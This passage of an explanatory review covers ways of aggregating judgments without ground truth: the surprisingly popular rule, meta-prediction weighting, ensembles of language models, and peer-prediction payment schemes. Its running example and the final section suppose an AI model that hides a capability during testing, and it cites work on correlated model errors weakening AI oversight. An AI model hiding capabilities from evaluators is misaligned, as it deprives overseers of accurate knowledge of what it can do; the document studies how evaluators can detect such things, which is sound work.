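Prelec and colleagues consider two other ways people might depart from the model. First, members might predict the vote they would expect if the answer they think likelier were correct, without averaging across both answers. On the first panel they would then predict 30% or 5%, for an average of 12.5%, and the rule would still pick yes. Second, members who find the task too hard might predict an even split. Prelec and colleagues say this moves the result towards the majority's answer but does not change the direction of the correction. But on the first panel, the correction would become too weak to pick yes once about forty of the hundred members, spread evenly across both camps, predicted 50%.

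Dishonest predictions are another risk. If sixteen of the "no" voters predicted that everyone would vote "yes", the average predicted share of "yes" votes would rise above 30% and "no" would win. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers.

### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on four kinds of question, for a total of 490 items.

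| Questions | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city the state capital? | 51 MBA students, 32 volunteers at Princeton and 33 people from MIT, in three separate studies | 50 in each study |
| True-or-false trivia | 39 online workers | 80 |
| Is this skin lesion benign or malignant? | 25 dermatologists, in two groups | 80 |
| Is this artwork worth more than $30,000? | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students, in two studies | 90 in each study |

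Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the items for which respondents also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence, and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose voters were most confident on average. The last of these differences was not statistically significant.

The gains varied widely between topics. The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals, compared with 14% on trivia. Respondents' average predictions fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When predictions are this close to an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority's answer.

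For art, the rule helped by lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, since 25% was already more than respondents had predicted.

These figures do not show how much the rule would help on ordinary questions. The rule can only improve on a majority vote when the majority is wrong, and the researchers chose many items that tend to mislead a majority. Each statement about a capital named the state's most populous city, which often isn't the capital. For the trivia study, they used pilot surveys to pick a set in which the majority was wrong on about half the items.

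Small studies may also miss a real advantage of the rule. Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal respondents who were right 75% of the time on their own and 86% of the time by majority vote. With fifty questions and thirty respondents, the rule's advantage reached statistical significance in only about 40% of the simulated studies. Finding no difference in a study of that size is therefore weak evidence against the rule.

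### More than two answers, and rankings

With three or more answers, several of them can get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore use a second formula, which they call the prediction-normalized vote. For each answer *k*, the asker computes:

(share of votes for *k*) × sum over every answer *i* of (share for *i* predicted by *k* voters) / (share for *k* predicted by *i* voters)

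An answer scores well if its voters expect many votes for the other answers, while voters for the others expect few votes for it. On the first panel, yes scores 0.30 × (1 + 75/13), or about 2.0, and no scores 0.70 × (1 + 13/75), or about 0.82. The two scores have the same ratio as the probabilities that the two camps put on yes, the correct answer, which are 80% and 33%. The formula picks the camp that would be least surprised by the truth, and we can use it without knowing the truth. With two answers it always makes the same choice as the simple rule, so it also fails in the rumour case.

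The formula assumes that the people who vote for an answer believe in it more than anyone else does. Prelec and colleagues give an example with three answers in which this assumption fails. One group puts 40% on the first answer and votes for it. A second group puts 45% on the first answer but 55% on the second, and votes for the second. If the first answer is correct, the second group is the least surprised, so the formula wrongly picks the second answer.

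In a ranking task, each possible order counts as a separate answer. Four items have 24 orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, and nobody could predict the share of votes for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) avoids this problem by asking people for less, such as the item or order they think others are most likely to choose.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024) gives a condition under which a minority of experts is large enough to recover the true ranking. In its model, every voter sees a distorted version of the true order, but experts see a less distorted one. With four items and non-experts who rank them at random, the condition requires 11% of voters to be experts if each expert has a 74% chance of getting the whole order right, and 42% if that chance is 54%. Smaller minorities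 may also succeed, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

These shares apply to an unlimited number of voters, and a real poll needs enough votes to estimate them. On real datasets, Hosseini and colleagues found that, even with small samples, surprisingly popular voting did significantly better than the Copeland rule, which ranks items by how many others they beat in pairwise majority votes. A model with three levels of expertise also fitted the data better than one with only experts and non-experts.

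### From votes to probabilities

A vote doesn't record how sure a member is, so an evaluator who puts the probability at 51% counts as much as one who puts it at 99%. Several later methods therefore ask each member for a probability and for a prediction of the group's average probability, called a meta-prediction. On the first panel, the members who have seen the transcript report 80% and expect an average of 45%. The others report 33% and expect 39%. The actual average is 47%.

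**Confidence-based surprising popularity.** *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) adapts the original rule to these reports. The asker picks yes if the average probability is higher than the average meta-prediction. The answer is therefore yes for the first panel (47% against 41%) and no for the second (47% against 58%). In theory, members with stronger private evidence always have more influence on the result, which is not true of the original rule. The new version also did better than the original on a set of 500 questions. However, it produces only an answer, not a probability.

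**Weighting by meta-predictions.** Martinie and colleagues average the members' probabilities, weighting each by its distance from that member's meta-prediction. In their model, this weight grows as a member's belief moves further from the shared prior, so it measures how much the member has learned in private. On the first panel, the weights are about 35 for each evaluator who has seen the transcript and 6 for each of the others, which gives an average of 66%.

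The method can also make a forecast worse. If the answer on the first panel were no, the five evaluators who had seen the transcript would be the ones misled, and their large weights would raise the average from 35% to 44%. Martinie and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not improve every forecast, but they expect it to help across many questions because experts will have larger weights on average.

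They tested it on 500 true-or-false science statements from school worksheets, with 459 participants who each judged 100 of them. After weighting, they extremized the result. On a scale where 100 is a perfect score, this beat the simple average by 6.6 points and the minimal pivot by 4.2. Extremizing alone added only about 0.4 points to the simple average, so most of the gain depended on the weights. The method beat the extremized average by about 9 points on the hardest statements, but the two did not differ significantly on the easiest. It also made no significant difference on forecasts of college basketball games, perhaps because none of those forecasters were experts.

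**Knowledge weighting.** Palley and Satopää's method relies on the asker being able to check meta-predictions as soon as everyone has reported. As Peker and Wilkening (2024) describe it in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, the asker chooses the weights that bring the weighted average of the meta-predictions as close as possible to the group's actual average probability, then applies the same weights to the probabilities themselves.

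On the first panel, the meta-predictions are 45% and 39% and the actual average is 47%, so no weights between 0% and 100% can combine them to match it. The asker has to give the informed members a total weight of 142% and the others −42%. These weights combine the probabilities of 80% and 33% into 100%, the right answer. On the second panel, the method gives 0%, which is also right. But the result depends on a difference of less than 6 points between the two meta-predictions, and an error of one point in the gap between the meta-predictions and the actual average would move the final forecast by more than 8 points. Real forecasts will be less tidy, and Peker and Wilkening had to cut off some results below 0% or above 100%.

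Peker's **surprising overshoot** method counts how many members report a probability above the group's average, and how many give a meta-prediction above it. If the average is well calibrated, each member's two numbers should usually fall on the same side of it. On the first panel, thirty probabilities but no meta-predictions are above the 47% average, which suggests that shared information is holding the average down. On the second panel, all the meta-predictions are above 47%, so the average is too high. The difference between the two counts determines the direction and size of the method's correction to the average.

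Peker and Wilkening's recalibration method starts by estimating the shared prior. A member with no private information expects the others' average probability to equal their own. The asker therefore fits a straight line through the group's probabilities and meta-predictions and takes the point where the two are equal as the prior. On the first panel, this point is exactly 40%.

The second step pushes the average away from that prior. The average of 47% has odds of 0.89, and the prior has odds of 0.67, so the group's private information has multiplied the odds by 1.33. The asker then multiplies the average's odds by 1.33 raised to a power, *γ*, which sets how far the average moves. Peker and Wilkening take values of 1.5 to 2 for *γ* from earlier research on extremizing. The adjusted average is then 58% to 61% for the first panel, and 22% to 28% for the second, where the prior is about 61%.

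### A direct comparison

Peker and Wilkening tested these methods on 908 forecasting tasks, each with 79 to 99 participants. The tasks covered school science, state capitals, art prices and American football. The table gives each method's result on the two panels and its average Brier penalty on the 908 tasks, where lower is better.

| Method | First panel (yes is correct) | Second panel (no is correct) | Average penalty | Reduction |
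|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 47% | 47% | 0.190 | – |
| Minimal pivot | 53% | 36% | 0.168 | 12% |
| Knowledge weighting | 100% | 0% | 0.161 | 15% |
| Weighting by meta-predictions | 66% | 44% | 0.159 | 16% |
| Surprising overshoot | Above 47% | Below 47% | 0.158 | 17% |
| Recalibration | 58–61% | 22–28% | 0.135–0.138 | 27–29% |

Extremizing the simple average away from 50%, with the same settings as the recalibration, gave an average penalty of 0.194 to 0.201. It improved most good forecasts but made the bad ones much worse. The simple average was on the wrong side of 50% in 284 tasks. Extremizing pushed it further in the wrong direction in all of them, while recalibration did so in 207.

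Many of these mistakes came from a general tendency to believe the statements. In 263 tasks, the statement was false but the average probability that it was true was above 50%. Recalibration lowered the forecast in 223 of those. It also wrongly lowered the forecast for 167 true statements, though the overall result is better.

The advantage of recalibration depends heavily on the type of question. It was significantly more accurate than the other methods on science and state capitals, but the methods did not differ significantly on art prices or football. Science statements make up three quarters of the tasks, so they dominate the averages. Some of the 908 tasks repeat the same questions with new participants, so the full set provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

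Recalibration also needs members to differ in what they know. Peker and Wilkening left out two tasks with impossible estimated priors, one of which was −136% for "Centimetres are a measure of length". Almost everyone knew that answer, so the fitted line was nearly parallel to the line of equal values, and small errors greatly shifted the point where the lines crossed. An asker could easily spot such a case and would hardly need help with the question.

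A less visible failure can occur when there are more than two possible states of the world. Peker and Wilkening construct an example with three, in which an event has a probability of 0%, 40% or 70%. The evidence common in the 40% state leads people to make higher forecasts than they do in the 70% state. The method then moves the average in the wrong direction when the true probability is 40%. Peker and Wilkening expect such cases to be rare.

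### Do people who predict others well know more?

Knowledge weighting assumes that people who know the right answer also predict other people's answers better. This holds in the model. On the first panel, where the answer is yes, evaluators who have seen the transcript predict a 25% yes vote and miss the actual figure by 5 points, while the others miss by 17. If the answer were no, only 5% would vote yes. The evaluators who had seen the transcript would then be wrong and would miss by 20 points, while the others would miss by 8. In both cases, the group that is right predicts the vote better because its members give more weight to the actual state of the world.

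The evidence on people also supports the link, but most of it is indirect. Knowledge weighting beat the simple average in Peker and Wilkening's comparison, which would be surprising if the link did not exist. Wilkening and colleagues found that people who were right more often on similar questions also contributed more to the group's final decision under their method. But that method gives more weight to people with a larger gap between their own probability and their meta-prediction, and a person can have a large gap without predicting others accurately.

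*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) describes a related hypothesis that more sophisticated people can predict what less sophisticated people think, but not the other way round. Suppose someone asks two people which US state is closest to Africa. One says Florida and the other says Maine, and both predict that the other will say Florida. The person who says Maine knows the common answer and has rejected it, so a method based on this hypothesis ranks Maine first. The hypothesis is unlikely to hold for everyone, though, because an experienced pollster might predict the public's answers very well without knowing any geography.

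### What meta-predictions cannot recover

Kong compares a method's forecast with the forecast of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence and knows how common each signal is. The method's regret is the largest squared difference between the two forecasts across all the situations that the asker cannot rule out. A regret of 0.0225 means a gap of 15 percentage points in the worst case.

| Situation | Regret with forecasts alone | Regret with meta-predictions as well |
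|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters, one of whom has seen everything the other has and more | At least 0.0225 | 0 |
| Two forecasters with independent evidence, given the outcome | 0.0225 to 0.0250 | 0.00144 to 0.00255 |
| A very large group with independent evidence of the same quality, given the outcome | At least 0.093 | Approaches 0 |

The lower figure in the second row is a proven limit on every method, and the upper figure is a numerical estimate for the best known method. Meta-predictions therefore reduce the worst-case gap from about 15 points to between 4 and 5. Forecasts alone can leave a gap of about 30 points in a large group, however many people take part.

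The first row shows how a meta-prediction can identify the better-informed forecaster. The first forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70% and expects the second to say 30%. The second says 30% and expects the first to say the same. The first knows the second's evidence and so can predict the second's forecast exactly. The second doesn't know what extra evidence the first has seen, and so expects it, on average, to make no difference. The asker should therefore use 70%.

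An asker can also ask what each forecaster expects the other to expect, and so on. In all three situations, the regret falls to zero as the asker adds more levels, although few people could answer the later questions.

Even unlimited levels of prediction do not always help. Kong gives an example in which two people each see the result of a private coin flip and are asked whether the two results differ. Together they have enough information to answer with certainty. But neither can infer anything about the answer from their own flip, so both say 50%, both expect the other to say 50%, and every further prediction is also 50%. To get the answer, the asker would have to ask each person what they saw.

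## Do these methods work when the evaluators are language models?

An asker can easily and cheaply collect a hundred answers from language models, either by putting the question to one model many times, with some randomness in each answer, or by asking several different models. Meta-predictions can help only if some answers rest on information that the others lack. It is unclear whether either approach meets that condition, because repeated answers from one model all draw on the same training, and different models have learned from overlapping data.

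### Polling five open models

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested both kinds of group on questions with two possible answers. They used five openly available models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). For each question they collected 25 votes per model at each of two temperature settings, which control how random the answers are. In separate prompts, they asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100, and for the percentage of language models that would answer yes.

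They then tried five rules: the majority vote, the most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models, each polled separately at the higher temperature.

| Question set | Questions | Single answers | Majority of 25 | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 10–28% | 9–29% | 8–29% |
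| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | 61–80% | 61–80% | 60–82% |
| Com2Sense (does this scenario make sense?) | 100 | 52–76% | 28–77% | 33–75% |
| Predict-the-Future (events after training ended) | 100 | 49–53% | 45–54% | 48–52% |

None of the rules consistently beat a single answer, even when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 125 votes from all five models. Confidence was a poor guide because it tracked agreement almost as closely as it tracked accuracy. On the exam questions, 12% of GPT-oss-120B's single answers were right, but its most confident answers were right on only 3% of the questions.

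The study had too few questions to reliably detect a modest improvement. On BoolQ, GPT-oss-20B's majority answer was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for its single answers. The 95% interval for the majority answer's accuracy is 72% to 88%, so the gain may not be real.

The Com2Sense results also look unreliable. GPT-oss-120B was right in 65% of its single answers, yet its majority answer was right on only 41% of the questions. Both figures can be correct only if its votes were fairly evenly split on most of the questions that the majority got wrong. In that case, a second batch of 25 votes would change the majority answer on about fifteen of the hundred questions. But the majority answer changed only about six times between the two temperatures, across all four models tested on this set. So the two accuracy figures probably don't describe the same answers.

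### Shared errors, with and without a right answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues blame correlated errors for these failures. Their yes-or-no questions are poor evidence of correlation, because two models that are both wrong on such a question always give the same wrong answer. Their mathematics problems are more informative because they have many possible wrong answers. They took 128 problems from each of two sets, MATH and AIME, collected 200 answers to each problem, and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. A single wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of a model's wrong responses on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME. When several models failed the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

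This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also cite *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable and their training more similar.

Raising the temperature doesn't make the answers independent. Between the two settings, a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant benefit from temperature when three models estimated the weights of people and small objects from photographs. Combining different models helped. On one photograph, two models guessed too low and the third too high, so the median was closer to the truth than any of them. Averaged over these tasks and a third one on product prices, the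 median of the three models beat 68% of individual guesses. Numerical errors can cancel when models lean in opposite directions, but when models share a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, there is no opposite error to cancel it.

Models might agree simply because they have learned the same facts and the same misconceptions. To check this, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and had models respond to each by choosing A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet several pairs of models agreed more often than chance. The measure was Cohen's kappa:

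(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each model picks each letter, so two models would not score highly just because both often picked B. The highest score was about 0.35. For two models that use the four letters equally often, this means choosing the same letter for 51% of the strings, instead of the 25% expected by chance. Something in the strings must have made both models more likely to choose the same letter.

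Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to similar built-in tendencies, which could come from similar designs or training methods. The experiment shows that models can agree without any relevant knowledge, but not how much of their agreement on real questions has the same cause. The figure of 0.35 is also the highest for any pair, not a typical one.

### Why the surprisingly popular rule failed

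Suppose 25 of the 125 pooled votes are for yes, the correct answer, and 100 are for no. The surprisingly popular rule picks yes if the average predicted share of yes votes is below 20%, as it would be if most of the models predicted few yes votes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that their models predicted vote shares much better than they identified correct answers. A model can know what other models tend to say without knowing whether they are right. If all five models in the example predict about 20%, the gap between votes and predictions almost disappears, so small errors in the predictions decide the result. Accurate predictions help the rule only when they come mainly from the members who know the correct answer.

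The experiment also departed from the conditions of the theorem. The prompt asked about language models in general, but the researchers compared the predictions with the votes of one model or of these five, so a correct prediction about language models in general could still be wrong for the models tested. The votes and predictions came from separate prompts, whereas the theorem assumes that a member's vote and prediction rest on the same signal. The researchers also gave no model evidence that the others lacked, whereas on the panel of a hundred evaluators, the transcript gives some members such evidence. The results are good evidence against polling ordinary models in this way, but the experiment didn't test the rule on models that have read different documents.

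### The reversed rule on the hardest questions

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reversed the surprisingly popular rule on Humanity's Last Exam, picking the answer that the original rule rejects. The reversed rule was right 80% of the time. They conclude that the original signal systematically points to the wrong answer on this set.

The set has only 35 questions, so 80% is 28 right answers, and the original rule must have been right on the other seven, or 20%. The paper also reports an accuracy of 5.7% for this set, or two of the 35 questions, without stating which method produced it. If that figure is for the pooled majority vote, a reversed majority would score 94%, and the surprisingly popular rule did better than the majority, by seven right answers to two.

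The result for single answers doesn't depend on that assumption. Across the five models, single answers were right about 20% of the time on average, so reversing an answer picked at random would also have scored about 80%. The reversed rule did well because the models were usually wrong on these questions, so its score isn't evidence of a fault specific to the surprisingly popular rule. An appendix to the paper lists this set among those where the rule brings large gains, which contradicts the main text but would fit a rise from 5.7% to 20%.

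Such low accuracy on yes-or-no questions is unusual, probably because the exam excluded candidate questions that leading models answered correctly. An asker could use a reversed rule only if they knew in advance that the models would mostly be wrong.

### Learning which models to trust from their agreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) improves on the majority vote by using correlations between models' answers over thousands of questions. The method doesn't require any correct answers, or the models' confidence or predictions of the vote.

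Their starting point is a weighted vote. Suppose a question has *K* options and a model is right with probability *x*. If the models' errors are independent, the best weight for its vote is

log((*K* − 1) × *x* / (1 − *x*))

With two options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% model outvotes three 60% models. With four options, the weights are 3.30 and 1.50, so three 60% models that agree outvote the 90% model. Three independent models would rarely all choose the same one of the three wrong options, which makes their agreement strong evidence. But real models often choose the same wrong option, so these weights can make their agreement count for far too much.

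Finding the weights requires each model's accuracy, which Ai and colleagues estimate from how often the models agree. With two options, two independent models with accuracies *x* and *z* agree at a rate *a*, where

2*a* − 1 = (2*x* − 1)(2*z* − 1)

Suppose models A and B agree on 66% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The left-hand sides are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*x* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64 for model A, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C. With more models, the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the agreement rates.

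Ai and colleagues also adapt the surprisingly popular rule. From past answers, they calculate how often each model gives each answer when another model gives a particular one, and use these rates to predict the votes on a new question. Their "inverse" rule then computes what the prediction would have been if each model had given an answer other than its own. With two options, this amounts to adding the predicted votes to the actual votes, whereas the original rule subtracts the predicted votes.

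One of the paper's examples shows how the two rules differ. Two models are always right and two others guess. On one question, the reliable models answer yes and the guessers answer no. Each reliable model's vote can be predicted perfectly from the other's, so the predicted number of yes votes is 2.33. Only two models vote yes, which is fewer than predicted, so the original rule picks no. The inverse rule adds the actual and predicted votes for each answer, which gives 4.33 for yes and 3.67 for no, so it picks yes.

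In this example, the two reliable models agree because both are right, so predictable votes are a good sign. On the Philadelphia question, by contrast, the votes for the wrong answer were predictable because people shared a false belief. Ai and colleagues shuffle the order of the options, so the prior favours no option, and their predictions don't reflect which wrong answer is tempting on a particular question. The original rule then has no shared belief to correct.

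The tests used human-style preference judgments between two responses (UltraFeedback), exam questions (MMLU), and predictions of whether mothers in India would listen to health messages (ARMMAN). The table gives results for a group of four fairly strong models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56,380 | 109,820 | 11,785 |
| Options | 2 | 4 | 2 |
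| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular, from past answers | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse rule | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Weighted vote | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The weighted vote beat the majority by 0.5 to 1.5 points. It beat the best single model by about half a point on two of the sets and trailed it by 0.6 points on MMLU. Coming close to the best model is useful because someone without an answer key would not know which model that was.

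Ai and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of strong and weak models on each set, and the weighted vote beat the majority vote in 47 of the 48 cases. The largest gain was 14 points, on ARMMAN, with a score of 84.30%. Three other groups that also contained Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got exactly the same score. The weighted vote probably reproduced one model's answers in all four cases, so its largest gains may come from finding one strong model among weak ones rather than from combining information from several.

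A harder test used the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of them and the weighted vote on 24.8%, which is no better than guessing among four options. The correct option can get at most two votes, so the majority vote can succeed only by winning a tie. Weights help by breaking ties in favour of the stronger models.

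### Whether the two papers conflict

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably improve truthfulness when errors are correlated. This seems to conflict with the results of Ai and colleagues, who report consistent gains from agreement alone.

The two papers' results differ mostly because they tested different things. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models equal votes or used the models' reports about themselves and each other, on sets of 35 to 100 questions. Ai and colleagues used statistics from more than ten thousand questions per set, enough to estimate how good each model is. Their strong models typically gained one point, which would have been too small to detect in the smaller study. The papers agree about repeated answers from one model. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule can beat the majority vote when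 all members of a group are equally accurate and their errors are independent.

The method of Ai and colleagues also assumes that every model does at least as well as guessing, which agreement rates alone can't confirm. If their errors are independent, models that are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time agree exactly as often as models that are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time. On the 35 exam questions, where single answers were right 10% to 28% of the time, the method would therefore estimate that the models were right 72% to 90% of the time and give the most weight to the worst model.

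The method's accuracy estimates can be wrong when models share errors, even if every model is better than chance. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time but always give the same answer. A agrees with each of them on 58% of questions. The formula estimates A's accuracy at 58% and B's and C's at 100%. Real models are not identical, and Ai and colleagues still beat the majority vote when they deliberately combined strong and weak models from the same company. But the gains could disappear in a group with many near-copies.

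Denisov-Blanch and colleagues are right about a unanimous vote on a single question, because identical answers look the same whether they are correct or not. But their conclusion is too broad, because when models disagree across many questions, the pattern of disagreement can reveal which models are better. Someone who has only one question, or whose questions mislead every model, can't use that pattern.

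### How much a panel of fifteen models knows

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* took the majority vote of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote scored about six points below the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

If 15 models guessed at random and independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so luck alone could produce a figure as high as 98.4%. The models clearly weren't guessing, since all 15 were right on 95 of the questions. But on 22 questions only one to three models were right, and the votes don't show whether those models knew the answer or were lucky.

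No rule could be expected to get all of the hardest questions right, because some referred to a document the models had not been given or to a court ruling made after their training ended, and one had an error in an answer option. A more realistic target is the best single model, which got about 19 more questions right than the vote did.

Weighting the votes by accuracy would probably recover only part of that difference. The formula of Ai and colleagues would give the four strongest models 36% of the total weight, compared with 27% in an equal vote, so the other eleven would still win whenever they all chose the same wrong option. The models that failed a question usually did choose the same wrong option, so the formula would often count one misconception as several independent pieces of evidence.

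### Combining forecasts from models

An asker who knows the outcomes of some questions can also use them to train a formula that combines the models' forecasts. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, did this with probability forecasts from 15 models on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money. The models had to answer from memory, without searching the web.

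The main test used 94 questions that were settled after every model's training had ended. Douven trained two formulas on 160 older questions: a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight that can be negative, and a small neural network. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one.

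| Method | Brier penalty (lower is better) | True ranked above false |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.313 | 50% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 66% |
| Answering 50% every time | 0.250 | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 63% |

Both formulas beat the simple average and every individual model. Douven attributes this to the diversity of the models' errors. The logistic regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors were less correlated with the others', but with only fifteen models this tendency (a correlation of 0.48) is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The weights had almost no relation to the models' accuracy. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a high forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast.

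Reduced overconfidence explains much of the improvement more simply. The models' average forecast was so overconfident that replacing it with 50% every time would have lowered the penalty from 0.313 to 0.250, which is seven-eighths of the improvement that the logistic regression made. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' forecasts and scores 0.243. Its probabilities always stay between 27% and 73%, so it can't be very overconfident. But caution alone would not improve the ranking of true and false statements, so the trained formulas probably also found some real information.

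Memory of past outcomes distorts these comparisons. On the 208 questions Douven collected first, the average of five small models had a penalty of 0.345, 36% higher than the 0.254 for the average of ten larger cloud models. On the 94 newer questions, the gap was only 9%, because the larger models' penalty rose to 0.312 while the small models' hardly changed, at 0.340. This suggests that the newer questions were not harder in general and that the larger models already knew some of the older outcomes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was right on 70% of questions settled before its training ended and on 44% of those settled later.

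An asker who weights models by their results on old questions may reward memory of the outcomes rather than forecasting ability. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original 208 questions and ninth on the newer ones. Douven's formulas have this problem too, since all of their training questions were old enough for at least some models to have seen the outcomes.

### How models compare with human forecasters

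On the 208 original questions, the average of the 15 models had a Brier penalty of 0.266. The market's prices in August 2025, when the most recent model's training ended, had a penalty of 0.132. When Douven compared each model with the market on the date that model's training ended, the models' penalties were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. Remembering any of the outcomes would have made the models look better, so memory can't explain the market's lead.

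An earlier comparison was more favourable to the models. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 models with that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions from a live tournament, and found no statistically significant difference. The questions were still open, so no model could have remembered the answers. But 31 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Douven also points out that the people in the tournament made their forecasts separately, whereas traders in a market react to news and to each other. Matching a tournament crowd is therefore easier than matching a market.

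The chance-level results that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found on future events are not a limit on AI forecasting either. They asked five open models for one-word answers about events after the models' training had ended and gave them no recent news, whereas a forecasting system can look up what has happened since. Douven cites a 2024 study by Halawi and colleagues in which a language model with web search came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. To find out how good a particular AI forecaster is now, an asker would need to test it with search on unresolved questions and compare its forecasts with people's forecasts or market prices from the same day.

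## How can evaluators be paid for the truth when no outcome will check them?

People may never learn whether an AI model hid a capability during testing, so an asker can't use a proper scoring rule to pay the evaluators who judged it. Pivoting and the surprisingly popular rule don't solve this problem, because both assume that members report what they believe. To reward honesty without a known outcome, the asker must rely on the members' reports alone. Peer prediction does this by paying each member according to how their report relates to the other members' reports.

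### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme pays an evaluator a dollar for giving the same answer as a randomly chosen colleague. On the panel of one hundred evaluators, a member who has seen the telling transcript is 80% sure that the answer is yes, but expects only 25% of the others to say yes. If the others are honest, this member has a 25% chance of winning the dollar by saying yes and a 75% chance by saying no, so saying no triples the expected pay. If all thirty members who have seen the transcript say no, the whole panel says no and collects the dollar, and the asker learns nothing.

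*Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) analyses such schemes under the name "output agreement". A well-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same image, type words that describe it, and score points when their words match. The game has produced labels for more than 100 million images, but it gives players no reason to mention anything that only they would notice.

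Waggoner and Chen explain this success by proving that output agreement can draw out common knowledge, meaning what all members know, know that the others know, and so on without end. Suppose evaluators report probabilities and earn more the closer they are to a colleague's report. Each then does best by reporting what they expect the colleague to say. Someone who has seen the transcript believes the probability is 80%, but expects an honest colleague to report 45% on average. The colleague will reason the same way, which lowers the best report to 41% and then to 40%. For someone who hasn't seen the transcript, the best report rises from 33% to 39% and then to 40%. Both end up reporting their shared prior, so their reports contain no information from the transcript.

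With yes-or-no answers, the result can be worse. In an example adapted from Waggoner and Chen, there are three possible situations, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is no in the 40% situation and yes in the other two. Alice can tell only whether the 40% situation holds, and Bob can tell only whether the 25% one does. If the 25% situation holds, both are certain that the answer is yes. But Alice thinks there is a 58% chance that the 35% situation holds, in which case Bob would honestly lean towards no, so she says no to match him. Bob can work this out, so he says no too.

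Paying for agreement still makes sense when most people know the answer, as with images. It can also work for a panel of specialists if the answer is common knowledge among them. It fails when the asker wants something that only a few members know.

### A limit on every payment rule

Waggoner and Chen prove that no payment rule can make honesty the only best choice in every group unless the asker adjusts the payments to what the members might know and how likely each signal is. The proof uses a group in which one member knows more than all the others.

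Suppose only one evaluator on the panel can look for transcripts. The other ninety-nine know only the prior, so their reports are the same whether or not there is a transcript to find. The informed evaluator's expected pay for each answer is therefore also the same in both cases. If yes pays better than no, it does so even when the evaluator found nothing. Paying the same fee for either answer would remove the reason to lie, but it would give no reason to tell the truth or to search for a transcript.

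Knowing the group's make-up wouldn't help the asker in this extreme case, because the other reports don't vary with the truth. On the original panel they do, because the transcript reaches 30% of the other evaluators if the answer is yes and 5% if it is no. All the methods below depend on such variation.

Even then, honesty is never the only stable outcome in practice. Waggoner and Chen prove that whenever members choose from a finite list of answers, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody's answer depends on evidence. If everyone else ignores their evidence, a member gains nothing by using their own.

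### When the asker knows the rates

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer prediction method in 2005. The asker must know the common prior and the chance of each signal, which on the panel are the 40%, the 30% and the 5%. The asker uses them to turn each evaluator's answer into a prediction of a colleague's answer. A yes becomes a 25% chance that the colleague will say yes, and a no becomes a 13% chance. The evaluator then earns a proper score for that prediction, with the colleague's actual answer as the outcome.

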